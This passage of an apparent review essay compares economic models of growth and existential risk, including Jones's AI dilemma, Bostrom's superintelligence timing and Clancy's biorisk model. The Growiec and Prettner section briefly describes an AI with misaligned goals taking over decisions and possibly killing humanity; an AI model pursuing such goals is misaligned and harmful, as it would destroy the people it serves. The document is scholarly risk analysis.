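In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also work out how far growth can slow before catastrophe becomes certain. Suppose technology grows like t^k, so that its yearly growth rate is k/t and declines over time. Survival is then possible only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

The December 2024 text has α − β instead of β − α, which would make the right side negative, but the derivation requires the form given here. With the simulation's values, k must be greater than 5. If k were exactly 5, growth would be 5% a year in year 100, 0.5% in year 1,000 and 0.05% in year 10,000. If γ were 1.1, k would have to be greater than 21.

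Growth can therefore slow a great deal, but it can't stop. If technology has a highest possible level, the world must eventually stagnate there, which makes catastrophe certain in this model. In his September 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner explains that surviving to infinity represents humanity not destroying itself, and leaves aside natural and physical limits on its future. But a limit on technology would affect the argument, because the planner reduces the hazard only by becoming ever richer.

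### Other ways of writing the hazard

In the simulation, the hazard rises only while people spend nothing on safety, and starts to fall as soon as they spend anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this looks wrong for the past century, when both the hazard and safety spending have arguably risen. The economist Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution, which theirs closely resembles, has the same feature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fix it by making the first safety spending extremely effective. The planner then always spends something, and the hazard rises and then falls smoothly. In the long run, it declines at the same rate as in the original simulation.

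They also try a hazard function based on redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption can cause a catastrophe, but only if every safeguard attached to it fails. Adding safeguards reduces the risk very quickly, so the hazard eventually falls at the rate (γ − 1)g. With γ = 1.5 and 2% growth, that is 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

A more general result is that, for any hazard function that meets a short list of conditions, acceleration makes survival more likely if survival is possible at all. For some of these functions, the planner doesn't let consumption grow without limit, even as technology continues to advance. It is therefore consistent to call for an end to consumption growth and to claim that faster technology reduces risk.

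The conditions require the hazard to respond at least as strongly to the share consumed as to the level of technology, which excludes cases where a society puts all its new wealth into safety and still becomes less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have thus shown that their conclusion doesn't depend on one particular formula, but not that money can always buy enough protection. Thorstad challenged the original version of the argument partly on this point.

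### Aschenbrenner's earlier model and Thorstad's objection

Aschenbrenner (2020) had already argued that existential risk could follow an inverted U, in a model that divides the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector. Each has its own workers and scientists. In the 2019 draft, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection or locks on nuclear weapons. Here β measures only how strongly safety goods reduce the hazard, and is not the β of the later model. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because, for example, the risk of nuclear winter depends on how many weapons there are, not on how many there are per head.

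The outcome depends on the difference ε − β, which he calls the scale effect. If consumption and safety both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). Suppose first that society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, and that total output in each sector grows by 3% a year. With a scale effect of −0.2, the hazard falls by 0.6% a year, and survival is possible without any special concern for safety. With a scale effect of zero the hazard stays constant, and with a scale effect of +0.2 it rises by 0.6% a year, so catastrophe is certain in both cases.

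If society instead chooses the share based on its preferences, growing wealth can shift people from consumption to safety, as in the later model. A moderately positive scale effect can then produce the inverted U. Aschenbrenner concludes that faster growth would raise risk at first but improve the chance of long-run survival, and that even a short period of stagnation could do substantial harm. But if the scale effect is large and the returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

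The scale effect has a counterpart in the 2024 model. When technology grows and x stays the same, consumption and the amount given up for safety grow in proportion, and the hazard rises with exponent α. So α plays the same role as ε − β in the earlier model, and the condition β > α limits its size. This assumption rules out something close to the hopeless case that Aschenbrenner's earlier model allowed.

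Thorstad considers this the best argument for the time of perils but is not persuaded. According to *Summary* (Harris 2023), a digest of Thorstad's paper, his main objection is that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for instance, grows with the ability to make and distribute biological materials. If people could limit their consumption and still face that danger, the model would give no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

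Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety would be enough. Reducing the risk from asteroids much further would require technology to deflect them, but mining companies and armed forces would probably use it too, which might increase the risk. Finally, he notes that real societies may not behave as they should according to the model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the old one. They have a good answer to his point about the source of risk, because technology now raises the hazard directly, through A^α, and the inverted U still appears. But their model can also be written as

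δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β

In this form, better technology reduces the hazard whenever consumption stays the same, because β is greater than α. The extra capacity goes into protection, which always outweighs the extra danger. Thorstad questions this in the bioterrorism and asteroid examples. If a small group could use a new pathogen however much consumption the rest of society gave up, lowering x would do little to lower δ. After the reply, the disagreement is therefore about whether giving up consumption can remove the danger, rather than whether consumption causes it. Shulman and Thornley's estimate supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner for the first few hundred billion dollars, but provides no evidence about technologies that don't yet exist.

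As for Thorstad's doubt about real behaviour, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from optimal, but argue that only a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower technological progress safer.

### The 2025 revision

In a revision dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate of technology would minimise cumulative risk, and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". They argue that growth can reduce risk when a dangerous technology already exists, because it brings forward technical solutions and makes people rich enough to pay for safety.

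This claim is more limited than the claim that faster growth is always at least as safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation of the limit. If running risky experiments faster makes them disproportionately more dangerous, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

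From this, 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely. That would follow only if technology were now growing more slowly than the safest rate. The safest rate could be positive and still be either 0.1% or 10% a year, and if technology is already growing faster than that, slowing down could reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no conflict between consumption and long-run survival below the safest rate, but above it, more growth brings more risk.

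## The view that growth has to be traded against survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed relies on people spending more on safety as they grow richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the same preference but reaches a more cautious conclusion. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argues that life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so a rich society may do best to let consumption grow much more slowly than it could, or in some cases not at all. In his simplest models, a society can only become safer by stopping growth, so a planner has to decide how much extinction risk to accept for a higher standard of living.

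### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones sets out the argument in miniature in a 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*. Each generation chooses whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π, it causes a disaster that kills them. A generation that does no research keeps its present consumption and runs no risk. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero and the welfare of the living at

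u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where c is consumption and the constant ū determines how much better life is than death. If g is small, research is worthwhile as long as

g > π/(1 − π) × v(c), where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c), the welfare from one more unit of consumption, converts the value of being alive into an amount of consumption, and dividing by c converts that amount into years. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people grow richer, so the condition eventually fails and research should stop.

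How soon that happens depends heavily on γ. Suppose each round of research adds 2% to consumption and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. With γ = 2, it is best to stop once people are about three times as rich as today, and with γ = 1.5, about seven times. With log utility (γ = 1), it is best to continue until they are about a million times as rich. If γ is below 1, the value of life settles at a fixed multiple of consumption, and a society may continue the research until a disaster happens.

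In a 2010 draft, Jones models a society where each generation can choose any growth rate, but faster growth kills more people. If γ is at least 1, growth gradually falls to zero. Jones allows the danger to be either one that kills people independently, as lead paint and asbestos did, or one that kills everyone at once. In the second case, a society lucky enough to survive until growth ends "goes on forever".

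The main model in *Life and Growth* is less stark, because research can also save lives. Scientists and workers produce either ordinary consumption goods or life-saving goods, such as new drugs, seat belts and pollution scrubbers. As people grow richer, more of them may move into life-saving work. Consumption growth might then fall from 4% a year to 1%, for example, but it never stops, and total output need not slow. This is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where technology keeps advancing while people give up a growing share of what they could consume. Aschenbrenner built his 2020 model by extending the one in *Life and Growth*. The sharp conflict between growth and survival comes from the roulette version, which Jones later applied to AI.

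### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that Jones published in a journal in 2024, society has an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. It chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before shutting it down for good. Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. With probability e^(−δT), humanity survives and enjoys the higher consumption c₀e^(gT) forever. Otherwise, everyone dies. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

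e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g·u′(c)·c to each person's yearly welfare. It also adds a chance δ of losing that welfare, u(c), altogether. The population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. Society should stop when gain and loss are equal, which means when

v(c) = g/δ

To apply the rule, Jones estimates today's v from American figures that put the value of saving a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from about six today.

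With log utility, v rises by 1 each time log c does, so log c must rise by 4. This means consumption must grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 when today's consumption is 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, after 4.5 years.

| Curvature γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
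|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones doesn't give the row for γ = 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, but it follows from his formula. With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should shut the AI down immediately, even with log utility. At that growth rate, immediate shutdown becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", and someone who doesn't know whether the true risk is 1% or 2% can't tell from the log version whether to run the AI for decades or not at all.

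The formula has another odd consequence, which Jones doesn't point out. With log utility, the planner accepts a higher total risk when the yearly risk is lower. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, and the chance of extinction is 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%, because the planner runs the AI for so long. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk.

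People at different incomes should also disagree about the gamble. On Jones's curve for γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone who consumes twice as much as the average values it at 13 years. If the AI brings 10% growth, the poorer person should want to start it at any risk below 4% a year, and the richer person only at a risk below about 0.8%.

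### Why infinite wealth matters less than longer lives

Jones then asks what would happen if AI made people infinitely rich. In this second model, society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Consumption grows over time, at 2% a year without AI. Jones also includes births and ordinary deaths, so the effective discount rate is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate (ρ − b + m), which is 2% in his main case.

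With γ = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by at most a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that improvement. Discounted at 2%, a permanent welfare level of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, welfare falls short of 7 by 1/c, which shrinks by 2% a year. The discounted shortfall totals 1/0.04, or 25, so the future without AI is worth 325. Giving up 325 for a chance at 350 is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 25/350, or 7.1%. If AI brings 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the risk must be below 4.9%.

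Longer lives change the result much more, because the upper limit on how good each year can be doesn't limit the value of adding years. If AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, permanent welfare of 7 is worth about 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30%.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, deaths halved |
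|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

The high limits for longer lives depend partly on how the planner values population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts every additional person's welfare in full. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, starts from a limit of about 30% and tries other ways of valuing population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year,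 the limit rises to 52%. It is 36% if welfare increases only with the logarithm of population, and 8% if extra people add value even more slowly.

Greater patience lowers the acceptable risk if AI only brings wealth, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55%, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. In a case with longer lives, he lowers the discount rate by a similar amount, and the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate then brings the effective discount rate almost to zero, which makes the future with AI enormously valuable. But a planner who cares greatly about distant generations is unlikely to accept a 91% chance that they will never exist. Jones mentions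 that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas his planner treats the two as equally bad.

### Paying for safety, or waiting for it

Jones leaves out safety research, and grants that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be lowered any further. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a planner would pay to lower that risk. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over most important decisions. If its goals match human interests, output could grow about as fast as computing power, which they say has historically grown 20–30% a year. If its goals don't match, humanity may die out at once, or later when the AI gains a new capability.

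Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that builds up as people grow richer, until a chance event sets off the catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points every year. After a century it is 1% a year, and humanity has had a 61% chance of surviving that long. The chance of surviving two centuries is below 14%. A planner who looks only at the first few decades would see rapid growth and little danger.

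They find that a planner with bounded utility would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk can't be eliminated. This changes only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that Jones reaches a similar view in a later paper, where he estimates that averting catastrophic risk from AI is worth at least 1% of GDP a year in spending.

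*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) studies waiting instead of spending. It first drops the assumption that growth ends when society shuts the AI down. If consumption can still grow by 2% a year after that, society has less reason to keep accepting the AI's existential risk. In the nearly logarithmic version of Jones's main case, the optimal time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

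Houlden then lets society pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. A six-month pause cuts that risk by 5% or 10% of its original value. Houlden reports that the pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by 10%. The gains reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

If society can choose the length of the pause, the original results again favour waiting only when safety improves quickly and either curvature or the discount rate is low. But in August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code for this part. The code had found choices that were better than similar ones, without checking whether a very different choice would be better still. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed, though Houlden left that table unchanged.

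The correction makes sense because a planner with γ = 2 gains little from AI and so loses little by waiting for it. A rough calculation on Houlden's assumptions, with a 2% discount rate and the yearly risk falling by about 10% for each year of pause, gives a best pause of about fifteen years, which raises welfare by about 1%. The same calculation gives a very small gain from a six-month pause, whereas Houlden reports a loss, so the six-month results may also need checking. Houlden warns against taking any of these numbers too literally.

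### What changes if stopping is dangerous

The main objection to Jones's models is that they assume nothing else can destroy society once it gives up research or shuts down the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that a stagnant world stays in danger.

Adding this danger to the roulette model takes one more symbol. If a generation that does no research has a probability q of dying in a catastrophe anyway, research is worthwhile when

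g > (π − q)/(1 − π) × v(c)

Now only the extra risk from research counts. If stopping research is at least as dangerous as continuing it, society should never stop, however rich it becomes.

In the AI models, the risks that remain after stopping AI affect the decision to stop only if AI would have reduced them. Houlden points out that a 1% yearly extinction risk from other sources has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra 1% a year. In Jones's first model the discount rate cancels out, so a background risk that AI leaves unchanged doesn't affect how long to run AI. In his second model, a planner may accept far more risk from AI if it makes the world safer in other ways.

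The table below extends that second model to give the highest one-off extinction risk the planner should accept, both at Jones's effective discount rate of 2% and for a much more patient planner. It assumes γ = 2, 10% growth from AI and no change in ordinary death rates. Jones doesn't make these calculations, and the background risk of 0.1% a year is Stern's illustrative figure.

| Background risk | Effective discount rate of 2% | Effective discount rate of 0.1% |
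|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% a year, unchanged by AI | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% a year, halved by AI | 7.3% | 26% |
| 0.1% a year, ended by AI | 9.6% | 51% |

The objection changes the limit by a few percentage points for the planner with the higher discount rate, but raises it about a hundredfold, from 0.5% to 51%, for the patient planner. Jones's finding that concern for the distant future calls for extreme caution therefore holds only if the world without AI is very safe or AI would do little to make it safer.

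The 51% limit also depends on the planner having to choose now between adopting AI and giving it up forever. A planner who could wait for a safer AI would usually have no reason to accept nearly that much risk.

### The risk of dying while waiting

Bostrom takes the objection further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that the world without superintelligence is unsafe for everyone now alive because they will all die of something. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of existing people, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence cured ageing and disease. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If success would add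 only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

These limits again apply to a choice between now and never. In his timing model, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research progresses, while people keep dying at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m₁, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch comes after

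t = (1/r) × log[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years

or immediately if this is negative. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the wait is eight months. Either way, the launch comes when the remaining risk is about 19%, because from then on people lose more by dying of other causes than they gain from a safer launch. Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour short waits, because waiting either achieves little or finishes the job quickly.

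Bostrom also gives the best wait under other assumptions. For the case that starts at 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because distant years of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. It is often best to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on safety tests. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. He says that his analysis doesn't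 by itself support any particular policy.

Like Jones, he finds that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off also usually favors launching sooner.

The paper's conclusions depend largely on its decision to count only existing people. In the online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint, or endorse it all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances.

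### The best choice and the safest choice

None of these planners aims to minimise the chance of extinction. In Jones's first model, the safest choice is always to leave the AI off, but his planner with γ = 2 accepts a 4% chance of extinction in order to consume 57% more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge acceleration by the chance of survival, whereas Jones judges AI by expected welfare. Even if Jones is right that a society should run a dangerous AI for a few years, or forgo one that brings only wealth, that does not show which choice makes human survival more likely.

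Binder's timing model comes closer to minimising the risk, because it counts only extinction and leaves out ordinary deaths. With AI risk falling by 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule is to wait until AI risk is about 1%. If AI risk starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years, and the total chance of extinction is about 4.6%, including the background risk, which ends when AI arrives. Launching after Bostrom's 9.4 years instead raises the total to about 19%.

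Someone alive today, however, has a better chance of benefiting with Bostrom's earlier launch date. If ordinary deaths run at 2.5% a year, about 61% of the present population would die during the longer wait. Ignoring the small background risk, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch is about 39% on Binder's date and about 64% on Bostrom's. Binder worries that selfish actors who want to survive will accept riskier gambles than humanity should. If so, better safety techniques might not reduce existential risk, because these actors could use them to launch sooner.

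## The view that faster science brings dangerous capabilities sooner

Jones and Bostrom ask when society should use a single dangerous technology. Research funders usually face a broader choice, such as whether to pay for reforms that would make all of science more productive. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether such reforms would still do more good than harm if they also gave terrorists engineered viruses sooner. Clancy is an economist who led the innovation policy programme at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead wrote his model of earlier AI for the same organisation.

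Clancy gives an example in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose reforms make science 10% faster, so that after ten years it is about a year ahead. A cheap kit for genetic engineering, due in year 10, then arrives in year 9. If advanced AI still arrives in year 10 and can protect people from engineered viruses, the reforms have created a year of danger that the world would otherwise have avoided. Clancy concentrates on biology because universities still do most of the fundamental work there, whereas companies lead in AI. He considers science as a whole because funders can't confine some reforms, such as better peer review or more visas for scientists, to the safe fields.

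### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces his model by imagining a parent whose child will be born just as small groups become able to make such viruses. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d each year of dying in a biological catastrophe. Clancy calls this period the time of perils, but uses the phrase only for biological dangers and does not assume that lasting safety follows. The parent can't prevent this period, but can pause science for a year to delay it by a year.

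The pause spares the child one year of extra risk. If the child dies, there will be no grandchild either, so the pause is worth 2dU, where U is the welfare of one lifetime. But it also makes the grandchild slightly poorer and shortens the grandchild's life. (The child loses nothing, because discoveries take decades to benefit most people.) If x is the share of lifetime welfare lost through lower income and y the share lost through worse health, the pause costs about (x + y)U. The two sides balance when

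d = (x + y)/2

For income, Clancy assumes that a year of science makes people 0.25% richer in every later year. He measures welfare by the logarithm of income and gives a healthy year at today's income a value of 2, so x is 0.0025/2, or 0.125%. For health, he notes that world life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years annually and credits science with 56% of that, or about 0.19 years. The average life is 72.8 years, so y is 0.26%. The break-even risk is therefore about 0.19% a year. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, it rises to 0.26%, because every generation after the first benefits from the extra science.

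Clancy in effect values a year of life at two years' consumption, while Jones values it at six. Using Jones's figure would reduce x to about 0.04% and the break-even risk to 0.15%. The change is modest because most of the benefit comes from health.

### The whole world instead of one family

In the full model, Clancy adds up the welfare of everyone from now on, first with normal science and then with a one-year pause. He expects the dangerous period to begin in about 15 years, and thinks an engineered virus could spread worldwide within weeks or months. But he assumes today's science takes 74 years to benefit the average person, with 20 years for discoveries to become technologies in rich countries and another 54 for those technologies to reach that person.

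Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide to what science will do. Transformative AI or the collapse of civilisation could cause such a break. The basic model leaves out the effects of science after a break, so the 2% works like a discount rate. It implies a 74% chance that present trends still hold when the danger begins, but only a 22% chance when the benefits arrive. Clancy chose a fairly high rate because it strengthens the case for a pause.

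Clancy bases his estimate of the size of the danger on a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The participants included superforecasters, who have good records in predicting events over a few years, and experts on biological threats. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 10.25%. From these and related answers, Clancy infers how much the yearly risk of death would rise once the dangerous period begins. He gets 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts.

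The next table gives the value of spending a dollar on science, as a multiple of the value of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the simple version of the model, a one-year pause permanently lowers population growth from 0.6% to 0.5967% a year. In the more realistic version, which Clancy prefers, the number of births stays the same and the health gains shrink as lifespans approach 120 years.

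| Added yearly risk of death | Simple version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 | 48 |

The value of science falls to zero at an added risk of 0.1545% a year in the simple version and 0.1315% in the other. These break-even risks are close, even though the value of science differs by a factor of almost five between the two versions. At the higher rate, engineered diseases would kill the equivalent of 1% of humanity every six and a half years. The experts' estimate is between a quarter and a third of the break-even risk, and the superforecasters' is less than a sixtieth.

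Changing when the dangerous period starts makes little difference to the break-even risk. If the period would begin next year, and a pause could still delay it, the break-even risk in the simple version falls from 0.1545% to 0.132%. But if scientists have already published everything a terrorist would need, a pause can't delay the period, and faster science is worthwhile at any level of danger short of certain death.

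### Extinction as a separate loss

So far the model treats extinction only as a very large number of deaths. Those deaths are included in the estimates above and make up more than half of the experts' 0.0385%. But extinction would also destroy any future after the break in present trends, which the basic model gives no weight. This omission doesn't matter as long as science doesn't affect the chance of reaching that future.

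Clancy therefore adds a second risk, the yearly probability of extinction during the dangerous period. He infers about one in 625,000 from the superforecasters' answers and one in 4,375 from the experts'. The experts' estimate of the added risk of death is 18 times the superforecasters', but their estimate of extinction risk is 143 times as high. At risks this small, his formula comes to nearly the same thing as a simple rule. A pause is better if

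yearly extinction risk × value of the future > benefit of a year of science

He measures the value of the future in years of the whole world's present welfare. In the more realistic version, his figures imply that all the benefits of a year of science are worth only about eleven days of that welfare on the superforecasters' estimates and about eight days on the experts'. The next table shows how valuable the future must be for a pause to be better.

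| Yearly extinction risk | Simple version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 625,000 (superforecasters) | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| 1 in 4,375 (experts) | 472 years | 95 years |

Anyone who accepts the experts' estimates and expects civilisation to flourish for another five centuries should prefer the pause. The superforecasters' estimates favour the pause only if the future is far more valuable than that, though such a future would not surprise people who think about the very long run. If today's population could live at today's standard for a million years, one more year of danger would reduce expected welfare by the equivalent of 1.6 years at the present level, compared with a benefit of at most 53 days.

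The answer also depends on the discount rate for this later future. Clancy calculates that if incomes keep growing by 1% a year and population stays constant, the future is worth 18,967 years at a rate of about 0.05% and 95 years at 1.4%. He mentions a colleague's report that used 0.2%, which would make the future worth about 1,750 years on the same assumptions. The experts' estimates would then favour a pause, and the superforecasters' would favour faster science.

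Clancy favours faster science. He gives a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are closer, he gives a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries are still to come, and a 50% chance that faster science could not help to end the danger. Multiplying 25% by 50% and again by 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He recommends that funders treat speeding up science and reducing risk as separate goals, and mostly ignore how one affects the other.

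Clancy acknowledges that even a 6% chance could outweigh the benefits of science if enough is at stake, but he declines to do the calculation because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. On his figures, a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk would outweigh those benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But this includes only the cases in which faster science is harmful. In some of the other cases, faster science would help end the danger sooner and make extinction less likely, and he doesn't estimate by how much.

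### What ends the dangerous period

In Clancy's main model, only a break in present trends ends the dangerous period, and science doesn't affect when that break happens. An extra year of science makes the period start earlier but doesn't change when it ends, so the world spends a year longer in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that faster progress shortens the dangerous period depends on assuming instead that progress also makes the period end sooner.

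Clancy thinks their assumption may be right. American medical research funding roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and scientists ran even more trials for COVID-19 than would be expected from its potential death toll. If engineered viruses became an obvious threat, research on defences might grow just as quickly. Clancy says faster science would then shorten the dangerous period.

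Faster science brings dangerous capabilities sooner if the increase in speed lasts, but not if it amounts to a single extra year of science before the danger begins. Suppose the dangerous period would run from year 15 to year 65, with the experts' extinction risk throughout. Clancy doesn't compare the two kinds of acceleration in this case, but the comparison shows how much depends on which kind it is.

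| Change | Start | End | Years in danger | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 15 | Year 65 | 50 | 1.14% |
| One-year lead, outside event ends the danger | Year 14 | Year 65 | 51 | 1.16% |
| One-year lead, science ends the danger | Year 14 | Year 64 | 50 | 1.14% |
| Science 10% faster throughout, science ends the danger | Year 13.6 | Year 59.1 | 45.5 | 1.03% |

If science gets a one-year head start, the dangerous period begins and ends a year earlier but lasts just as long. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, such a head start reduces risk only by skipping a year at today's hazard rate. Clancy assumes that engineered viruses can't yet cause extinction, so under that assumption the skipped year carries no extinction risk from them. A funder who wants to shorten the dangerous period therefore has to speed up science during that period.

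Better science might also make each year of the dangerous period safer, even if it can't end the danger. In Clancy's model the period lasts fifty years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to the exposure. To compensate, the extra science would have to reduce the yearly extinction risk by about 2%. Clancy roughly estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by 0.26%. If it reduced the extinction risk from engineered viruses by no more than that, the earlier start would still raise the overall risk of extinction.

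### Fixed and moving end dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord sets yearly risks aside and considers only when humanity's history ends. Suppose humanity has five years left and quality of life, now 1, rises by 1 each year. Advancing all progress by a year would make each remaining year as good as the following year would have been.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
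| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Advanced, fixed end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Advanced, end moves forward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity gives up a year worth 1 and gains a year worth 6. If the end also comes a year earlier, the first four years are each worth 1 more, but humanity loses a fifth year worth 5.

Besides the death of the sun, Ord's examples of fixed ends are an asteroid impact and a supervolcano eruption. His examples of ends that progress might bring forward are nuclear war, resource exhaustion and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He doesn't say which kind is more likely, and stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He complains that historians and economists have shown how much progress has improved life without asking whether it also brings the end closer.

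Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem partly because their models often let progress continue forever. In those models, every year that progress skips is replaced by a better one later, so the loss never appears. Discounting future welfare can also hide the loss. If each year in the table counts for 10% less than the year before, the advance with a moving end changes from a loss of 1 to a gain of about 0.16, because the improvements come early and the lost year comes last. Ord finds this defense of progress troubling because it works only by giving less weight to the people who bear the loss.

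Someone who is unsure which kind of end to expect can compare the gain in one case with the loss in the other. Advancing progress is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed end exceeds today's quality of life divided by the final quality. In the table, that threshold is one in six. In Ord's own example, the last years of the future are ten times as good as the present, so the threshold is 10%. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

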